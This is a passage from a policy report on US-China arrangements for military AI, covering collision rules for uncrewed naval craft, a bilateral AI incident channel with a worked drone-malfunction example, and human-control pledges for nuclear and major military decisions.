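Navies can largely apply their existing rules for crewed ships to uncrewed and autonomous systems, and the 2024 report starts from the ordinary collision regulations. But the existing agreements have gaps. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then hit it, and the drone crashed. *Uncrewed but Confident* judges that such flying would have violated the US-Russian incidents agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

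The US-China rules of 2014 have a similar gap. They take their definition of a military vessel partly from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship has a crew, so they seem to leave out uncrewed warships. They prohibit commanders from shining lights at another ship's bridge but do not mention blinding a camera or jamming a control link. Their ban on boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent may not protect uncrewed ones. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that some rules also require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping human lookouts on duty. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* adds that very few laws were written for such craft, whose legal treatment depends on whether they count as ships or vessels.

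Closing most of these gaps requires amendments, not a new treaty. Washington and Moscow could extend their agreement to uncrewed craft, as they extended it to non-military ships in 1973.

### Safer provocations

Rules could also encourage provocation, because a government may send more drones into disputed waters if both sides know that the drones will keep their distance and stop on command. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, argues that uncrewed vessels suit hostile acts short of war because they are increasingly cheap, stealthy and versatile, and because maritime law often does little to penalize whoever sends them. Baker expects escalation to be hard to predict, since the sender may misjudge what the target is willing to do in response.

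Shugart sees a possible benefit in this. A leader who has to respond to a rival can destroy a machine without killing anyone, so uncrewed craft may add a "half-rung" to the escalation ladder between a protest and a deadly attack. The two effects can occur together, with more frequent clashes but fewer that lead to war. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger, and a crewed ship nearby could turn a bloodless clash into a deadly one. Rules should at least not let states attack uncrewed craft without consequence, which is another reason to make whoever causes damage pay for it.

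CNAS also warns that either side might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. Its proposal would let either side suspend them at any time, except for a ban on carrying nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. This right makes the rules easier to sign but removes their protection when accidents are most dangerous. Requiring a day's notice of suspension would be a reasonable compromise, because captains would at least know that they could no longer rely on the rules.

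### China's objection to the patrols

Many of the likely encounters would happen on American patrols that China considers unlawful or provocative. gCaptain reported that at maritime talks in November 2025, the two militaries reviewed recent encounters between their forces and the Chinese navy condemned American freedom-of-navigation operations. Kühn and Williams quote a Chinese paper on nuclear risks which states that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management", and they interpret this as a complaint about the patrols. If China objects to the patrols themselves, rules that make them safer would, from its point of view, only help them continue.

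An agreement could state that following it concedes nothing about whose waters these are. This would remove one reason to refuse but would not give China a reason to accept. China's own uncrewed craft might give it one. Baker ranks China second to the United States in developing and deploying uncrewed vessels, so its navy also stands to lose craft to jamming, ramming and capture. A rule that protects Chinese craft would be easier to defend in Beijing than one that protects American patrols.

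### Official steps and who should go first

Official work in 2025 and 2026 has been mostly civilian or national. An international safety code for autonomous ships entered its first operational phase on 1 July 2026, according to Ramidi's *The MASS Code*. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, which sets the rules for merchant shipping, had planned to have voluntary guidance in effect by 2025 and binding rules by 2028, so the work is running late. A civilian code can give navies common terms, but it will not set rules for how they treat a rival's craft. In September, Allison (2026) reported in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* that Britain's defence ministry was still deciding how to regulate and classify its navy's uncrewed surface vessels.

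None of these steps is an agreement between rivals. American and Chinese officers could start one in their maritime working group. The American delegation to the group's May 2026 meeting included the Coast Guard as well as the navy and air force, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). This matters because the 2014 rules leave out China's coast guard. Meanwhile, uncrewed craft are spreading. *Salaknib 2026* (Warren, 2026) describes American and Philippine troops practising with a group of uncrewed surface vessels in Casiguran Sound in the Philippines in June 2026.

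CNAS proposes that the United States first declare publicly, in coordination with up to nine other countries, including Japan and the Philippines, that its uncrewed craft will follow certain rules. The United States would then seek small amendments to the US-China agreements, and later a fuller bargain. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably give away little, because it would program its craft to behave this way anyway. A navy with predictable vessels also has fewer accidents, even if its rival's vessels are unpredictable.

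This order could make it harder for China to treat the rules as its own. Shugart admits that an American first move might make Beijing more suspicious, and China would have little left to write if Washington had already announced a text with its allies. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, which endorsed the 2014 code for crewed ships at a meeting hosted by China, might be a better place to draft the rules. CNAS recommends the symposium's working groups as a model, and China tends to prefer multilateral arrangements when verification is involved. Drafting there would be slower, but in the meantime the United States could program its own craft to keep their distance, tell the PLA what to expect from them, and leave the wording of a common rule open.

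## Dialogues and incident channels between Washington and Beijing

Rules for encounters can give a ship's captain a few extra minutes to think. After an accident, the American and Chinese governments have hours or days to decide what it meant, and they will judge it better if they can ask each other about it. Experts from both countries have discussed the dangers of military AI since 2019. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

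### What unofficial experts can do

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A professor can suggest a rule without committing anyone to it, whereas Beijing may treat the same suggestion from an American official as an offer. Edelman adds that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies on every question, so they rely on outsiders for some of that work.

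American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the meeting and the years of work that led to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the dialogue around 2020, when participants were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. For a while the two sides misunderstood each other. Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform". They understood their differences only after both had written down their definitions.

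The participants also tested principles on hypothetical crises. In one, a weapon's algorithm goes wrong and kills a pilot from another country, and the country that owns the weapon says the death was unintended. The participants quickly saw that, with relations as tense as those between the United States and China, nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a great deal to show how it made its weapons safe. A former senior American official, who spoke anonymously, thought this persuaded the Chinese to discuss details as well as principles. In another session, on acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level" and suggested that one American might die as a result, though the former official thought he might have been joking.

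It is harder to show that such talks affect official decisions. The American participants met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards, so their ideas reached the government. One participant told DefenseScoop that without Track II work, Biden and Xi probably would not have agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but the participant has a reason to credit Track II work, and the release of ChatGPT a year earlier may have put AI on the leaders' agenda anyway.

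The evidence from 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Experts in both countries proposed ways to report AI incidents before their governments agreed on a channel, so the governments may have taken the idea from them. But a hotline is an obvious idea that the governments could have thought of themselves, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the revival of official talks to an April 2026 announcement by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. An official text that adopted something distinctive from the unofficial talks, such as their definition of an autonomous weapon, would be stronger evidence of expert influence.

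### From Geneva to Manhattan

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about military uses. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who hosts the Brookings podcast, calls the attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The two governments held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years, although Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

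Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They began after about four months, and by then the emphasis had moved from military AI to the misuse of civilian models by criminals and terrorists.

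At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

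### Two versions of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and each government published its own account of the results afterward. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

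| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
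| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are otherwise almost identical. The names probably differ because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence". But specialists use "super intelligence" much more narrowly. If an American drone with ordinary image-recognition software hit a Chinese ship, an official who wanted to avoid using the channel could argue that the drone contained no "SI". A one-sentence definition of the term would prevent this.

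Neither passage mentions the armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry announced separately that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). AI incidents and military crises therefore have separate arrangements on paper, and an accident involving a military AI system could fall under either.

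### The exchange due in November

When a reporter asked in October about the date of the next meeting and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue take place* (2026). Another ministry seems to be in charge on the Chinese side, probably the Commerce Ministry, given where the September talks took place.

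Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange testing methods and create a direct alert channel through a dialogue in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

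Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), and Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. There seems to be no public account of a separate working session of officials, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. There is also no public sign that the PLA or the Pentagon takes part in the dialogue.

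### How a channel could work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has offered the fullest design. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the US-China maritime talks. It would have four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
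- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. For military AI "in the physical world", Godek and Elmgren would adapt the maritime talks, the defence policy talks and the defence telephone link.

The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In their earlier IAPS proposal, Elmgren and Koh define it as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and endangers life or property so seriously that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition covers an AI program that spreads through hospital computers in several countries, but it would exclude most military accidents. A drone that nearly hits a frigate, for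 example, needs no large-scale response but may still start a crisis. A military channel needs a lower threshold, such as any dangerous act towards the other side's forces that nobody ordered.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Sisson offers categories that could help, separating technical failures from government decisions. A failure may be an error that engineers can identify, one they cannot, or a distorted signal from the natural world. Governments may disrupt or destroy something on purpose, by accident, or through someone acting without authority. In the same collection, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, suggests that the two countries should agree on definitions of these acts and on a common list of failures.

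Each side must also give someone the authority to send and receive messages. For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the government's AI testing centre. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models, but neither body commands the PLA. A partial solution may be to copy the staffing of the American centre that exchanges missile launch notices with Russia, which a State Department official runs with a serving military officer as deputy. A PLA officer in a similar post could pass a naval report to the Foreign Ministry, if the navy were willing to share it with that officer.

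In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who best understand a failure usually work in companies or universities, while those who can decide what to do about it work in government. Xiao, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, would therefore start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a more formal channel later.

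Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and keep accusations and intelligence out of them. Officials could adapt an existing template, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. They also need to know that a message is genuine, since AI can now imitate a general's voice. Kahl proposes that the two sides agree on ways to verify text and voice messages and promise never to fake each other's communications.

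The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is too long to wait after an accident. A written notice that the recipient only has to acknowledge could avoid much of this delay. The American and Russian launch notices work better than the telephone link partly because nobody has to hold a conversation. A Chinese duty officer who needs political approval to discuss an incident could still have standing permission to confirm receipt.

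Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to use the channel regularly outside emergencies, so that it keeps working. Kahl's idea of notifying each other about exercises with drone swarms would give them a regular reason to use it. But routine use can create false confidence, since Chinese staff answered test calls on the defence link and then did not answer in a crisis. Drills should therefore include fictional bad news.

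The design must also cover what happens after one country notifies the other of an incident. The experts who met in Thailand were drafting standards for this stage because neither country would let the other investigate its accidents. They wanted to give each side reason to trust that the country that owned the weapon would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the problem was fixed. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to the Sisson collection, proposes logs that separate errors engineers can explain from errors they cannot. The distinction matters to a rival because an unexplained error is more likely to happen again.

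The two countries may disagree about how binding these arrangements should be. Elmgren and Koh want notices to be voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian's *What China and the US will discuss in the November AI dialogue* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that a spoken agreement is not enough. It calls for rules on which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. That is stricter than the leading American proposal, but the commentary does not commit the Chinese government, and it addresses runaway models rather than naval drones.

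### A notice about a faulty drone

Suppose an armed Chinese drone is taking part in a naval exercise in the Philippine Sea. After a software update, the drone mistakes an American patrol aircraft for a practice target, turns towards the aircraft and locks on with its radar, as it would before firing. Operators on a Chinese ship override the drone after 40 seconds. The American crew reports that a Chinese drone prepared to shoot them down, and officials in Washington have until morning to decide whether to send fighters with the next patrol.

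Three hours after the incident, the PLA sends a notice with the contents below.

| Item | What the notice contains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Time, position, and the fact that a drone locked its radar onto an American aircraft | Nothing, because the American crew recorded it |
| Intent | Nobody ordered the act, and operators stopped it | The drone can act wrongly for up to 40 seconds |
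| Present state | The drone has landed | Very little |
| Wider risk | The PLA has grounded other drones with the same software | A temporary gap in Chinese patrols |
| Request | American aircraft should stay 20 kilometres from the exercise until midnight | Little, but China could use such requests to keep aircraft away |
| Follow-up | A contact, and a promise of more information within 24 hours | Nothing yet |

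The notice does not describe the drone's software, the flaw in it or how the drone recognises targets. The Pentagon acknowledges receipt without accepting the explanation, asks whether drones at other bases are also grounded, and holds back the fighters for a day. At the next maritime meeting, Chinese officers report the cause and say when the drones will fly again.

Washington still has to decide whether to believe the notice. Suppose it initially considers a fault and a deliberate threat equally likely, and that the PLA promptly reports eight in ten faults but also sends a false notice after two in ten deliberate threats. A notice then raises Washington's estimate of the probability of a fault from 50% to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%.

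If PLA officers had to wait for political approval and reported only three in ten real faults in time, a notice would raise the estimated probability of a real fault only to 60%, and silence would lower it only to 47%. An American official who took silence as an admission of guilt would be wrong almost half the time. A channel can therefore cause a new kind of misreading if one side expects prompt notices and the other can't produce them. Frequent notices about minor faults would help, because each side would learn how quickly the other normally reports.

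### Weakness and deception

In the example, the grounding of other drones is the most revealing item, since the United States could learn from it where Chinese patrols will be thin. The PLA could leave it out, but would then lose its best evidence of good faith. The grounding is good evidence because American forces can partly check whether the drones have stopped flying, and because a government that had threatened the aircraft on purpose would have less reason to ground them. As a compromise, the PLA could report the grounding in general terms, without numbers or bases.

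States could also use notices to deceive. A navy might harass a ship with a drone and then blame the software. The channel makes this excuse easier to deliver, but a government can already make it in a press statement. Each use would make the next less believable, and frequent fault reports would make a state's weapons look unreliable. The greatest danger is a single important lie, such as a notice meant to delay a response during the first hours of an attack. No commander should therefore stand down defences because of a notice alone.

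The experts who met in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on them. The anonymous former official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their ideas to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report might get them there sooner.

### One channel or two

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because they think political disputes are especially likely to disrupt contacts between militaries. Beijing has cut off military dialogues in protest. But the civilian arrangement is also vulnerable to political disputes, since the AI talks began inside trade consultations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. A trade dispute could stop the AI dialogue while the naval officers kept meeting, as they did during the 2024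 arms sales dispute.

The advantage of a single channel is that officials can send a warning before they know whether an incident is military or civilian. Kahl points out that the same AI software may run on both military and civilian networks. In the first hour of a cyberattack by a runaway program, it may be unclear whether a ministry, a company or an army owns the program. If the channels are separate, an official may send the warning to the wrong one or assume that somebody else has sent it.

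A civilian official cannot explain why a PLA drone changed course, and the PLA is unlikely to let one speak for it. Two channels, one civilian and one military, would probably work better. Both would use the same form, and each would have to forward messages meant for the other. The planned memorandum between the two militaries would be a natural place to set up the military channel, and Godek and Elmgren's proposal to use existing defence channels would fit it well.

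### An exchange of practice or a deal

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange between technical experts on how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. They cite the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons as a model because each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons. They would also keep chip exports and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, since either issue could turn the talks into bargaining over concessions.

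Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including some on "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that this was more than the next phase of talks could achieve. By the end of September the two governments had agreed to the bare outline of an incident channel but had announced no red lines.

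For military AI, the modest approach leaves out too much. MacCarthy and Schonander's initial list of risks includes cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that damage critical infrastructure, but not a drone that threatens a patrol aircraft. A notification channel also requires a small bargain, because a state that reports its own faults and hears nothing back will soon stop reporting. McGuire's constraints on capability face the verification problems described earlier. A promise to report certain accidents lies between these two approaches, and each side could partly check the other's compliance because its own forces would witness many of the accidents.

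Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to see similar risks, so that neither feels it is doing the other a favour. A shared view of the risks also helped the US-Soviet naval agreement to last.

### Ranking the dangers or building trust

The essays by Sisson and Xiao differ on where to begin. Sisson wants the two countries to agree on how to prioritize possible crises, and considers three methods. They could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable ways each could happen, or start with the systems closest to military use.

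Ranking incidents by probability times seriousness is difficult when the probabilities are uncertain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a collision between drone ships has a 10% chance of happening each year and would do 10 units of harm, for an expected harm of 1. Suppose also that an error in missile-warning software would do 100,000 units of harm, but expert estimates of its yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. Its expected harm is then between 0.1 and 100, so it could rank below the collision or far above it. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities.

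The alternatives have gaps too. Nobody can foresee every scenario, and Sun warns that a system judged immature may suddenly come into use. Sun would deal with mature systems first while watching the newer ones. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, but thinks governments should act despite this uncertainty.

Replying in November 2025 in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) argues that both countries must first escape a "security dilemma", in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Xiao points to American export controls and technology alliances, which Beijing sees as attempts to contain China, and concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". On this view, a ranking of dangers will achieve little while each government suspects the other's motives for proposing it.

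Xiao is right that suspicion limits what the two sides will tell each other, but trust need not come first. The US-Russian launch notices have continued without it, and Edelman says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has run on mutual interest without mutual trust. Xiao's position is also less absolute than that phrase suggests, since the same reply welcomes Sisson's ranking as a "constructive starting point". By September 2026 Xiao was arguing for practical cooperation despite distrust, while still asking both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet.

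The maritime working group could agree on a form for reporting collisions and other dangerous encounters between uncrewed craft before the two governments settle on a method for ranking other risks. Such encounters are easy to foresee in many places, and the craft are already in service, so the encounters rank high by two of Sisson's three measures.

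## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major operations

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China has accepted no other norm on military AI so clearly, and the two countries have not agreed, for example, on how their drone ships should pass each other. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed on something similar for all major military operations.

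### How the pledge spread

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in 2022, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. They renewed the promise in *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the UN for all three. Trump was president by then, so the American promise had survived a change of government.

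China did not join the three-power text but agreed on a shorter one with the United States alone. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that China ended talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi affirmed the Lima sentence four months later, so that agreement evidently did not depend on ongoing nuclear talks.

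In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, headquarters and links that leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders. The table compares the wording of the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), with that of the two earlier pledges.

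| Text | What people must control | AI warnings and advice | Steps after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power pledge, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" |
| Lima, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Assembly resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Covered | Covered |

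The Lima sentence is the narrowest pledge. A government could let software detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response without breaking it, as long as a person made the final choice. The three-power pledge covers more, but each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

The Assembly took note of pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, but cited none from Russia. Russia's weapons may be part of the reason, although this is a guess and Russian diplomats have given other reasons. The American delegate complained at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that Russia had just tested Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Poseidon would be compatible with the Lima sentence, because a person would order the launch. A promise to control every critical step in "executing" the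 order would be harder to keep with a weapon that travels a long way underwater.

### Why the nuclear powers did not support the UN resolution

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list Argentina and Burundi among the opponents at the committee stage.

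The resolution first demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, which four of these governments had already promised in some form. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It then asks them to tell other states voluntarily what they have done.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution said too little about the potential benefits of AI. Japan abstained for similar reasons. Australia made much the same criticism but voted in favour to signal that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear doctrine. The objection is a weak reason for voting no, since the resolution calls for research into how AI could help to verify disarmament.

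Russia gave fuller reasons, according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that such talks belong mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of a wider discussion of strategic stability. The delegate also called the resolution premature, because governments share no definition of AI or of human control and could interpret any pledge as they liked. That last point is right. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

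Talks among the nuclear powers have not produced a definition either. In April 2026 an American official said the United States had given the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals on transparency and risk reduction, but diplomatic sources told Davenport's magazine that they could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

RSIS says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, and thinks those powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The request for published policies probably mattered too, because other governments could later cite those policies against the states that published them. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious during negotiations and that the nuclear powers still did not support it. Sponsors of similar texts may therefore gain little by weakening them to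 win great-power votes.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump and the Chinese account.

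| Account | Words used | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of large operations |
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" | Unspecified |
| China | AI "always under human control" | AI in general |

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. The presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

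Xi had already used China's phrase at the White House in September, when speaking about the development of AI in general, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The phrase could apply to a rule for weapons or one for chatbots, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account.

American officials have previously announced agreements that Chinese texts did not confirm. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said they had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed their shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Davenport found that Chinese statements affirmed neither. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese account of their summit kept "AI".

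The United States and China can disagree even about the meaning of wording they both publish. Both called for "strategic stability" after the May summit. Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Washington wanted competition calm enough to produce trade deals, while Beijing meant the phrase to also include respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan.

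Bessent's account is still plausible because it fits what Chinese diplomats have written about weapons since 2021. But Bessent is the treasury secretary and does not command American forces. A published order from either military would be much better evidence than an interview.

### What "involved" demands

Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which covers every engagement but assumes that machines will make decisions with a person somewhere in the process. He then spoke only of "major" operations, which would leave out a single drone firing on a ship, even though that could start a crisis between the two countries.

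He did not explain "involved", which could describe very different arrangements.

| The person's part | What happens if the person does nothing | Is this control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hears about the attack afterwards | The attack goes ahead | No |
| Can cancel the attack | The attack goes ahead | Only with enough time and a working link |
| Must approve the attack | No attack | Only with enough time and information to refuse |
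| Chooses the attack after hearing the software's advice | No attack | Yes, unless the person simply defers to the software |

A person controls a decision if they had a fair chance to reach a different judgement and that judgement would have changed the result. Someone who approves whatever the screen recommends is involved but has little control. The Lima sentence is better worded in this respect because it requires "control".

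### An alert, a target list and a swarm

Suppose an AI early-warning system detects 99% of missile attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in a million, an alert is about 99% likely to be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in a thousand, the same alert is about 91% likely to be real.

The radar may show the same thing on both days, so a person's knowledge of the political situation matters a great deal. But a leader who launched missiles in the crisis would still have about a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The Lima pledge would permit the launch because a person made the decision.

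The real error rates of such systems would be hard to know because, as RSIS notes, there is little data to train or test them on, and an enemy could corrupt that data. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's. Switzerland complained that the UN resolution might wrongly imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. This objection is fair as long as a person stands between the AI and the weapons, but that person may act on the AI's error. A stronger pledge would require confirmation from a different kind of sensor that does not use the same software.

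Decision-support systems raise a similar problem in conventional war. Suppose a system lists 200 targets, 20 of them wrong, and one officer has an hour to approve the list. That leaves 18 seconds for each target. If the officer catches one error in ten at that speed, 18 wrong targets stay on the list. With ten minutes for each target, the officer might catch seven in ten and leave six, but the review would take more than 33 hours.

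Either procedure would satisfy Bessent's description. A commander who wanted to finish the slower check in about an hour would need 34 officers, so much of what human control requires here is trained staff. States could agree that their forces must show reviewers the evidence behind each recommendation and record how many the reviewers reject. An officer who never rejects a recommendation adds little protection unless the software is almost always right.

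Suppose a commander sends a hundred drones to destroy air defences, and their software picks the targets for the next two hours. This seems to meet Bessent's condition because a person launched the operation, even if nobody makes another decision. China's 2022 paper sets a stricter standard, that people can suspend a weapon at any time. The swarm would fail that standard as soon as the enemy jammed its radio link.

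The commander can also keep some control by limiting in advance where the drones may fly, for how long and what they may attack. Sending them to attack radars in an empty area for 20 minutes leaves the software far less to decide than letting them hunt vehicles in a town until their batteries run out. Neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's account mentions such limits.

### Why the nuclear pledge was easier to accept

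China gave up very little by pledging at Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, no nuclear power lets software order a launch by itself, so the pledge matched existing practice. It doesn't limit missiles or warheads, and both sides can still use AI to find and track each other's forces. Rulers also have a personal reason to keep the launch decision for themselves, since handing it to a machine would mean trusting whoever programs it. For Chinese leaders, human control of nuclear weapons also means Communist Party control.

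A state would usually gain little by breaking the rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose automatic retaliation would raise a state's chance of striking back after a surprise attack from 90% to 95%, but add a 0.1% chance each year of a mistaken launch. If the state's leaders put the chance of a surprise attack at 1% a year, automation would let the state strike back when it otherwise couldn't about once in 2,000 years on average, but would cause a mistaken launch about once in 1,000 years.

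A state with more exposed weapons might decide differently. If it had only a 30% chance of striking back without automation, the system would allow retaliation that would otherwise have failed in 0.65% of years, far more often than it would cause a mistaken launch. The state would be much more tempted to automate, though it might still refuse because a mistaken launch could start a war that nobody wanted.

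The norm is therefore safest when each side's weapons and leaders can survive a first strike. This is awkward for the United States, which told the UN in 2025 that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. A larger, better-protected Chinese arsenal may threaten the United States in other ways, but it gives China less reason to automate retaliation. China would have more reason to automate it if American AI became much better at finding Chinese missiles and submarines.

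### How far China has bought in

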